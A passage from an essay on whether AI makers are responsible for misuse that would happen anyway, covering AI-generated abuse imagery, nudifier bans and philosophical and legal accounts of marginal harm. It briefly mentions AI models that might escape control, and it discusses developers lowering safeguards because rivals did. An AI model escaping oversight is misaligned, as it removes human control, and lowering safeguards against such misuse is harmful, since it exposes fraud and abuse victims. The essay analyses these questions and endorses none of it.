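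The Court was reasoning about a hypothetical market and did not report evidence that displacement had occurred. The British figures don't support its reasoning, because confirmed reports rose while AI material spread. They aren't a fair test of it either, since Britain bans both kinds of material and a producer gains no legal safety by switching. A more basic weakness is that the Court's reasoning assumes people abuse children to supply a market. Someone who abuses a child at home and records it is not responding to a shortage of images, so a substitute gives him no reason to stop.

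Synthetic material can also harm real children directly, because offenders can make it from pictures of a child they know or of a survivor whose abuse images already circulate. The charity and the helpline Childline run a service through which British children can report sexual images of themselves. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. These include fakes made with ordinary editing software, and some of the rise may reflect greater awareness of the service.

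A model may have been trained on images of real abuse even when its output shows no identifiable child. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Even if generated images replaced some real abuse imagery in the future, that would not undo the use of these victims' images.

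Synthetic images also take up the time of investigators, whom the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) describes as overwhelmed. Suppose a police unit can follow up 1,000 images a month, and all of them show real children. If 1,000 synthetic images arrive as well and nobody can tell them apart, half of the unit's work goes into looking for children who don't exist, and 500 images of real victims go unexamined. To make up for this, synthetic material would have to prevent a great deal of abuse, and there is no good evidence that it prevents any. The charity wants the law to criminalise synthetic material in all forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

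### Bans that set the baseline aside

Lawmakers have largely stopped asking how much AI adds to this kind of harm. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers genuine photographs and realistic forgeries, whether the forger used AI or older software. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

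The European Union has gone after the tools. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if the material is wholly synthetic. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits companies from offering a system in either of two situations:

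- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

The law also bans using any AI system to make such material. A company cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's tool does the same, or that its users already had Photoshop. The law describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, and that reason applies to a single image whether or not someone else would have made it. The law also mentions abuse "at scale", which is an argument about quantity, but the ban requires no proof of an increase.

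It makes sense to set the baseline aside for an app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent. The comparison is mainly useful for sparing honest users a pointless restriction, and such an app has no honest users. A general image generator has millions of them, and the law requires only that it have reasonable safeguards. This brings back a baseline, because whether safeguards are reasonable depends partly on the state of the art. If other companies get better at blocking these images, a company that doesn't improve its own safeguards can fall below the standard.

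### Objections to the bans

Some critics doubt that bans work. Mantzarlis reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy when the European ban took effect. Most relied on users ticking a box to say they had consent. At least two labelled their model as Qwen, an open model, so closing one site leaves the model available to others. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

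The evidence from the United States so far is also discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums around the time the Take It Down Act passed and MrDeepfakes shut down. They used the forums' sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate what would have happened without these events. Sharing of sexual deepfakes and requests for them both rose relative to that estimate. But because the two events happened so close together, the rise may have come from MrDeepfakes users moving to these forums, in which case the total across all websites could still have fallen. The study also appeared before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule.

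That rule addresses a real failing. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which complaints about non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got the same sort of material removed quickly. Shultz and colleagues object that removal still comes after the harm and relies on victims to find the images. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share the responsibility. The European Commission has begun asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

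The European ban is also limited to images that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Outrage over Grok helped produce the ban, but many of the images that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis. The ban would not cover those, although other laws might.

Others fear that the bans reach too far. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, warned before the final vote that developers of open models could be liable for what strangers do with those models, even after taking sensible precautions. The final text partly addresses this concern by making the corrections expected of a company depend partly on how it released its system. It is still unclear what a developer can do about a model that people have already downloaded and altered.

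In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups object more to the removal rule than to the criminal offence. They argue that a platform with 48 hours to act on a complaint will usually delete the material before checking it, and that people could use false complaints to take down lawful pornography, journalism or criticism. The Act requires complaints to be made in good faith but sets no specific penalty for false ones. It also protects platforms from liability for wrongly removing an image in good faith, but the Federal Trade Commission can take action against them for wrongly keeping one up.

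## If the harm would have happened anyway, is the maker still responsible?

A company that offers a nudifier in Europe can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival offers one too. Many people would also reject that excuse from a company whose chatbot writes fraudulent letters when five other chatbots would write them just as well. But if the victims would have lost the same money without the company's chatbot, it isn't obvious how the company harmed them.

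Better measurements would not settle whether the maker is responsible. If researchers established that withdrawing a chatbot that scammers use would prevent no fraud, they would know that its marginal harm was zero, but people could still disagree about whether its maker had wronged anyone.

### Worse off than otherwise

The excuse relies on a common definition of harm called the counterfactual account. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an event harms a person on this account if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

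The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg included a condition of this kind in his analysis of harm, which he developed to work out what the criminal law may forbid. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986), he tested the analysis on difficult cases and suggested that the right comparison might instead be with how the victim would have fared if the other person had acted as they should have.

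The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict on the maker. Suppose a company releases a chatbot without a filter, and people use it to commit 350 frauds. If the company had released nothing, the same people would have used a rival chatbot with weaker protections and committed 400. If it had released the chatbot with a filter, they would have committed 100. The company prevented 50 frauds compared with releasing nothing, but added 250 compared with including the filter, as it should have done.

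Feinberg also considered a boy who falls from a cliff towards certain death on the rocks. On the way down he touches a bare wire that a power company has carelessly left live, and he dies at once. Without the current he would have lived about another second. Feinberg concluded that the company did harm the boy, but much less gravely than in an ordinary killing. He cited a similar American case, *Dillon v. Twin States Gas* (1932), in which the court described the lost life as "too short to be given pecuniary allowance", meaning that it was worth nothing in damages.

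The rocks in this story are nobody's fault. When the backup is another company's chatbot, the other company can offer the same excuse.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose objections the MIT notes summarise, argues that the counterfactual account can't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If an aunt decides not to give her nephew £100, and a thief takes £100 from him, each has left him £100 poorer than he would otherwise have been, but only the thief seems to have harmed him.

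The other criticism is that the account overlooks some real harms. Gardner (2014) compares two mothers. Alice induces poor health in her son Alex. Barbara selects an embryo that will have poor health, and it becomes her son Billy. Alex is worse off than he would have been, but Billy would not have existed without Barbara's choice. If his life is worth living, the counterfactual account implies that she has not harmed him. *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman, 2004) disputes this, arguing that causing someone pain or injury can harm them even if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

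If Harman is right, the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway is somewhat weaker. A chatbot's letter that tricks a pensioner out of all the money in her bank account has helped to put her in a bad state, regardless of what a rival's chatbot would have sent. But a company can't use Harman's view to work out whether withdrawing the chatbot would do any good.

### A hundred beans from a hundred plates

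In an earlier example, two companies could prevent 60 frauds a year by acting together but none by acting alone. Each company's marginal harm is zero, because the frauds would still happen if only that company acted. The two marginal harms therefore add up to zero, even though 60 people a year lose money they could have kept. Marginal harms add up to the total harm only when the causes don't overlap, and here either company's failure to act is enough to let all 60 frauds happen.

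The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover remarks that if we accept this excuse, it is hard to find any wrong that people couldn't defend in the same way. Even a hired killer could say that someone else would always take the job.

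He begins with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 hungry bandits find 100 unarmed villagers eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal at gunpoint. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so they change their method. Each plate holds 100 beans, and every bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can say that he has harmed nobody.

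Glover argues that when a harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If 100 such acts together make a noticeable difference, each act counts as causing a hundredth of it. For example, if a lunch is a plate of 100 beans, a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates has taken the equivalent of one lunch.

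The principle applies well to propaganda. Suppose a false article moves each of 10,000 readers by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale of opinion. None of them will notice, but the total movement is the same as if 20 readers had each moved by five points. The two may not be equally harmful, since a small shift in many people may never change what any of them does. Glover was inclined to count such an act as harmless if its effects, combined with those of everyone else's acts, never became noticeable.

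He did not apply the principle to the weapons scientist, whose refusal would not make the weapons any less deadly if an equally able colleague took the job. Similarly, if a party would win an election by a thousand votes anyway, one more vote doesn't contribute even a small fraction of the victory. Many of the harms in this dispute involve both acts that add some harm and acts that add none. An extra fraudulent email puts one more person at risk, but an extra chatbot may give a fraudster nothing new.

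Dividing the blame, so that each of two companies is responsible for 30 of the 60 preventable frauds, is a poor guide to action, as Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are on their way to stand on a platform, which will raise a lift and save them. If you join the four, your share of the rescue is a fifth of 100 lives, or 20. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people by yourself. Judging by shares, you should join the four, but they would save the miners without you, and the ten others would die.

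### Judging what a group does together

Parfit held that an act harms someone only if it results in someone being harmed more than they otherwise would have been. He accepted that this has a strange result. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither person has harmed him, because he would have died anyway.

Parfit thought that X and Y act wrongly because together they kill the man. He thought it a mistake to assume that only the effects of each single act matter. On his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

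This needs a limit on who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If ten companies offer chatbots that will write a fraudster's letters, and any one chatbot is enough, the group contains all ten. A company whose chatbot refuses such requests isn't a member.

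Parfit's poisoning cases are closer to the safety clauses that let AI companies respond to their competitors. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. In one version, Y would have killed him whether or not X had poisoned him, so X and Y together are responsible. In another, Y kills him only because he is about to die anyway and killing him will save someone else's life. Parfit thinks that in this version Y does nothing wrong and X is the real murderer. Y would have left the man alone if X had not poisoned him.

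A company that lowers its safeguards only because a rival already has might compare itself to the second Y. If the rival had kept its safeguards, this company would have kept its own, so the rival alone makes up Parfit's smallest group. This is a better defence than "everybody does it", but it has strict conditions. The harm must be one that would happen anyway. The company must also gain something important for other people, as Y does by saving a life, and not just cut its costs. And it must be true that the company would otherwise have kept its safeguards, which outsiders can rarely check. In an industry with several developers, most of them could claim that someone else lowered their safeguards first.

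Another difficulty is that X and Y kill, whereas a chatbot's maker only provides a tool that someone else uses to commit fraud and that most people use harmlessly. The company still belongs to the group that made the fraud possible, which is a reason to object to what it did, but that reason may be weaker than the reason to object to what the fraudster did.

### The chance of being the one that matters

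Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to avoid appealing to groups. He argued that in many cases where one act seems to make no difference, it has a small chance of making a large one.

His example is a shop that sells chickens from factory farms. The butcher doesn't order a new chicken whenever a customer buys one. He waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another 25. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 therefore change nothing, and the twenty-fifth causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is:

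1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

More generally, suppose *n* people's acts together cause a total harm *B* and a total good *g*, and one of the acts, nobody knows which, triggers the harm. Each act then has an expected value of *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*. This is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good, so each person has a reason not to act, even though most of them make no difference to the harm.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains have a lot of slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, suppliers keep stock in reserve, and managers don't adjust their orders very precisely. One customer's purchase may therefore be far less likely to change an order than Kagan's calculation implies. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 25, the expected effect falls from one chicken to 1/400 of a chicken. The average effect of all purchases may still be one chicken each, but a customer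 is deciding about one more purchase, whose effect may be well below the average.

The same gap between the average and the next one appears with chatbots. Let *H*(*k*) be the harm when *k* companies offer an unprotected model. The harm from all *n* models is the sum of what each added when it arrived:

*H*(*n*) = *H*(0) + [*H*(1) − *H*(0)] + [*H*(2) − *H*(1)] + … + [*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)]

If the first unprotected model adds 60 frauds and the second adds none, the average is 30. A company that doesn't know whether it is first or second could treat 30 as the expected effect of its release, but one that knows it is second should expect to add none. Kagan makes this point about his own example by imagining a light over the counter that is green when another purchase will change nothing and yellow when the next will trigger an order. A customer who sees the green light knows that buying a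 chicken does no harm. A rival's equally capable model that is already on sale and no better protected is something like a green light.

So Kagan's argument works for a company that doesn't know whether its release will make a difference, but not for one with good evidence that it won't. He also admits that the argument fails when each act makes only an imperceptible difference and no single act triggers the harm.

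In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Julia Nefsky argued that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. On her view, your act can help if, when you act, the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act as you do. One more donation to a relief fund can therefore help even if the fund would have reached its target without it.

On her view, if the industry's behaviour is still undecided, a company that keeps its safeguards may be helping to prevent fraud, because the effort to prevent it might fail if too few companies are careful. If a downloadable model that does everything a fraudster wants has already spread too widely to be recalled, there may be no such effort left to contribute to. A company would then need some other reason to keep its safeguards.

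### When the effort belongs elsewhere

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, can argue that a company in this position shouldn't keep a useless safeguard. In Parfit's mine example, the fifth rescuer should go and save the other ten people. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and stops no fraud, while the same money could prevent 200 frauds by helping banks close mule accounts. Keeping the filter would then leave 200 people worse off. Glover accepts this logic even for work on chemical weapons, and sees no consequentialist reason to refuse it if refusing would have no other effects.

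The argument fails if the company is wrong about being replaceable, and the company can't ignore even a small chance that it is. Suppose it is 90% sure that every fraudster its filter stops will find the same help elsewhere, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the filter prevents 5,000 frauds a year. The expected benefit of the filter is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 frauds prevented, more than the 200 from spending the money on mule accounts. At 99% confidence, the expected benefit falls to 50, and spending the money at the banks would prevent more fraud.

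Small chances matter more when the possible harm is large. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. If a reactor had many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day, and its engineers ignored all of these chances, a disaster would happen fairly soon.

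A refusal may also change what other people do. Glover thinks this is the most promising reply to the weapons scientist. Turning the job down on moral grounds might make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could also do something more useful with his time. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as he dared, he would have to deceive people every day, and that habit might spread to the rest of his life.

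Sometimes such effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which reduces confidence further. The same could happen with safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that one company abandoning them could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time. A company that asks only what its own users would do if it dropped a filter will overlook this.

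Such effects depend on who is acting. Glover concedes that a scientist with a large family, no other job prospects and no influence on others might do more good by taking the job. Competitors would notice within a day if one of the largest developers dropped its filter, but hardly anyone would notice if a start-up with 2,000 users did.

Glover also considers whether it is unfair to leave a shared task to others. If eight people are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the other seven have to push harder. But if one supporter of a winning party stays at home, voting is no harder for anyone else, and Glover sees no unfairness in that. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of the essay for students, notes that someone who cares about fairness might still call it unfair. AI safeguards are more like the car, because a company that doesn't pay for them may make the task harder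 for companies that do by taking their customers.

### Taking part

Some people would refuse to take part in a harm even if refusing had no good effects. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. A company could similarly say that its chatbot will not write fraudulent letters, even if others do.

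Glover is suspicious of this principle. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who reaches a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The soldiers offer to free the rest if the traveller shoots one. Williams accepted that a strict consequentialist would have to shoot, but did not think it obvious that this was right, because people's sense of what they could live with having done is part of their integrity. Glover answers that someone who refused for the sake of his own integrity would be sacrificing nineteen lives to it. He compares such a person to a sinner in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion, which represents her one good deed. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that it is her onion, and then the onion breaks and she falls back into the lake.

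This objection is powerful when other people suffer because of a refusal, as the prisoners do. It is much weaker when a chatbot declines to write a fraudulent letter, because only the fraudster gains from the letter. If the refusal prevents no harm but also does almost none, a modest reason against taking part is enough to justify it. The objection becomes stronger if the company's filter also turns away honest users, who then lose out so that the company can avoid taking part in fraud.

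This also draws on a familiar legal idea. A getaway driver who knowingly helps a gang rob a bank is guilty even if the gang had a second driver waiting. His guilt depends on what he knew and chose to help with, not on what would have happened without him. A shop that sells crowbars to the public isn't guilty when a customer uses one in a burglary, although its owner could guess that this would eventually happen.

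The maker of a general chatbot is usually like the shop, because it knows that some people will misuse its product but not who they are. It begins to resemble the driver when it has identified an account being used for fraud and leaves it open. The fraudster's ability to move to another chatbot within an hour is then a poor excuse, because the company knows what it is helping with and could easily close the account.

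### The same total, different victims

A comparison of totals can also hide harm to particular people. Suppose a gang defrauds 1,000 people a year, all in Britain, because it can write only in English. It then gets a chatbot that writes good Finnish. A shortage of mule accounts still limits it to 1,000 victims, but now 700 are in Britain and 300 in Finland. The number of frauds hasn't changed, so by this measure the chatbot's marginal harm is zero.

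But 300 people in Finland have lost money that they would otherwise have kept, so the counterfactual account itself implies that they have been harmed. Meanwhile, 300 people in Britain have escaped a fraud and will never know it. Someone who cares only about the total can say that the British gains offset the Finnish losses. A Finnish pensioner who has lost her savings can object that a stranger's escape from fraud does not make up for the harm to her.

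The philosopher Wayne Sumner suggested to Feinberg that in cases like Billy's we could compare the child with whichever child the mother would have had instead. Billy is worse off than that other child would have been, so he would count as harmed after all. Feinberg thought the idea deserved further study but found it a sharp departure from the ordinary meaning of harm. Although the proposal was meant to support Billy's complaint, the same test would remove the Finnish pensioner's complaint against the gang, because she is no worse off than the British pensioner who would have lost the money in her place.

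The company might reply that when it released the chatbot, nobody could know which people would lose and which would gain. That is a reasonable answer if the release left everyone's risk the same. If each of a million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defrauded both before and after the release, then the release made nobody's prospects worse at the time. In the example, however, Finnish speakers had faced no risk before the release and faced some after it, and the company could have foreseen this. Asking whose risk a model increases is fairer than asking only whether total harm rises, but it requires figures for separate groups of victims.

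If the rival's chatbot would have written to the same 300 people in Finland, this company has not made any of them worse off. Their complaint must then be about what the companies did together, or about this company's willingness to help.

### Marginal risk and the virus laboratory

The LessWrong post that called marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems raised some of these objections more bluntly. David Krueger, an AI researcher, probably wrote it. The post has no byline in the usual place, but it promotes The Real AI, a newsletter that his forum profile also links to.

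The writer imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its staff then learn of a second laboratory that is just as careless. The writer says this obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

That is surely right, but a proper calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. One laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance if their risks are independent, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. The same is true of two AI models that might each escape control. The analogy therefore works for accidents but not for misuse, where someone refused by one chatbot may go to another.

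The writer also argued that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total risk of human extinction were 30%, one developer's share would be 3% to 10%, which would still be far too high.

A commenter replied that one developer's marginal risk could be much smaller than this, even when the total risk was terrible. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, each such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built determines what happens to the world. The risk then depends on the number of developers as follows.

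| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Risk of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk of almost 90%. Since the three are identical, each can say, like the two men with guns, that its withdrawal would make little difference. The writer accepted the correction and added a note that the dangers are also likely to be correlated, because developers use similar technology. If one developer's method is unsafe, the others' probably are too, which makes the risk each one adds even smaller.

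The commenter and the writer agreed that such a calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination. The writer thought that a developer facing a 72% chance of disaster would not want to go ahead even if no other developer did. The problem would then be like a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating and will cooperate if they trust the others to. This is more hopeful than a situation in which each developer gains by going ahead whatever the rest do, but it depends on the developers believing the figures.

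Another commenter objected that nobody at these companies justifies their work by saying that it adds only a little risk, and that they believe their involvement makes a good outcome more likely. The writer replied that the criticism was aimed at the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard in AI policy, not at anyone's motives. The objection still matters, because a developer who claims to lower the total risk needs different evidence from one who claims to add almost no risk. A developer who claims to lower it has to show that its work makes other developers' systems safer or that it is replacing a more careless developer.

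### What courts do with the excuse

Courts have long dealt with similar excuses. In a claim for damages, they usually apply the "but for" test, under which the defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. Applied strictly, this test would excuse two men who each fatally shot the same person at the same moment, so many legal systems make exceptions when more than one wrongdoer contributed.

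Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a man who worked in five asbestos mines, none of which protected him. Exposure in any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, so each mine's owner can argue that he would have become ill anyway. In some countries, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect him. Williams and colleagues think courts could treat AI companies the same way, for instance when several companies' models contribute to intimate images of one person, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

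Parfit's definition also fails to pick out a single group in the mines case. For the worker to stay healthy, at least four of the five mines would have had to protect him, and any four would have been enough. There are five such groups and no reason to choose one over another. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in his example of a mine rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. The courts avoid it by asking whether each mine failed in its own duty to the worker.

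The leading English case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), was about missing evidence. The claimants had developed mesothelioma after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos, and medical science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. No employer was more likely than not to be the cause, so the claims would have failed under the "but for" test. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that an employer could be held liable for having materially increased the risk.

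The courts then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In 2006 the Lords ruled that an employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now claim the full amount from any one of the employers responsible, which can then seek contributions from the others. The Lords' rule resembles Glover's fractions, while Parliament's protects victims whose other employers have gone out of business.

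A fraud victim who can't tell which of six chatbots wrote the letter is in a similar position to the *Fairchild* claimants. But the Lords meant their exception to be narrow. The employers clearly owed their workers a duty of care, whereas a chatbot's maker has no relationship with the victim, and it was a criminal who used the chatbot to commit the fraud. A victim would probably first have to persuade a court that the company owed her a duty.

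A company that once had safeguards may be easier to sue than one that never did. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and then weakens it because a competitor has weakened its own, it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Even then, under the reasoning in *Dillon*, a court might find the company liable but award little if the victim was about to suffer the same loss anyway.

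In planning law, this excuse can come up before any harm has happened. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales. It argued that refusing permission would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, because steelmakers would buy coal from another mine instead. The judge, Brian Preston, refused permission because of the mine's effects on both the climate and the nearby town and landscape.

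Preston was not satisfied on the evidence that another mine would replace this one. Replacement is often only partial. If a refusal led other mines to supply 80% of the missing coal, the new mine would be responsible for the additional emissions from the other 20%. He also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some other project might have the same one. A regulator could make the same argument to an AI developer. It would have more reason to do so than a court deciding on damages, because it could also refuse the next developer that applies.
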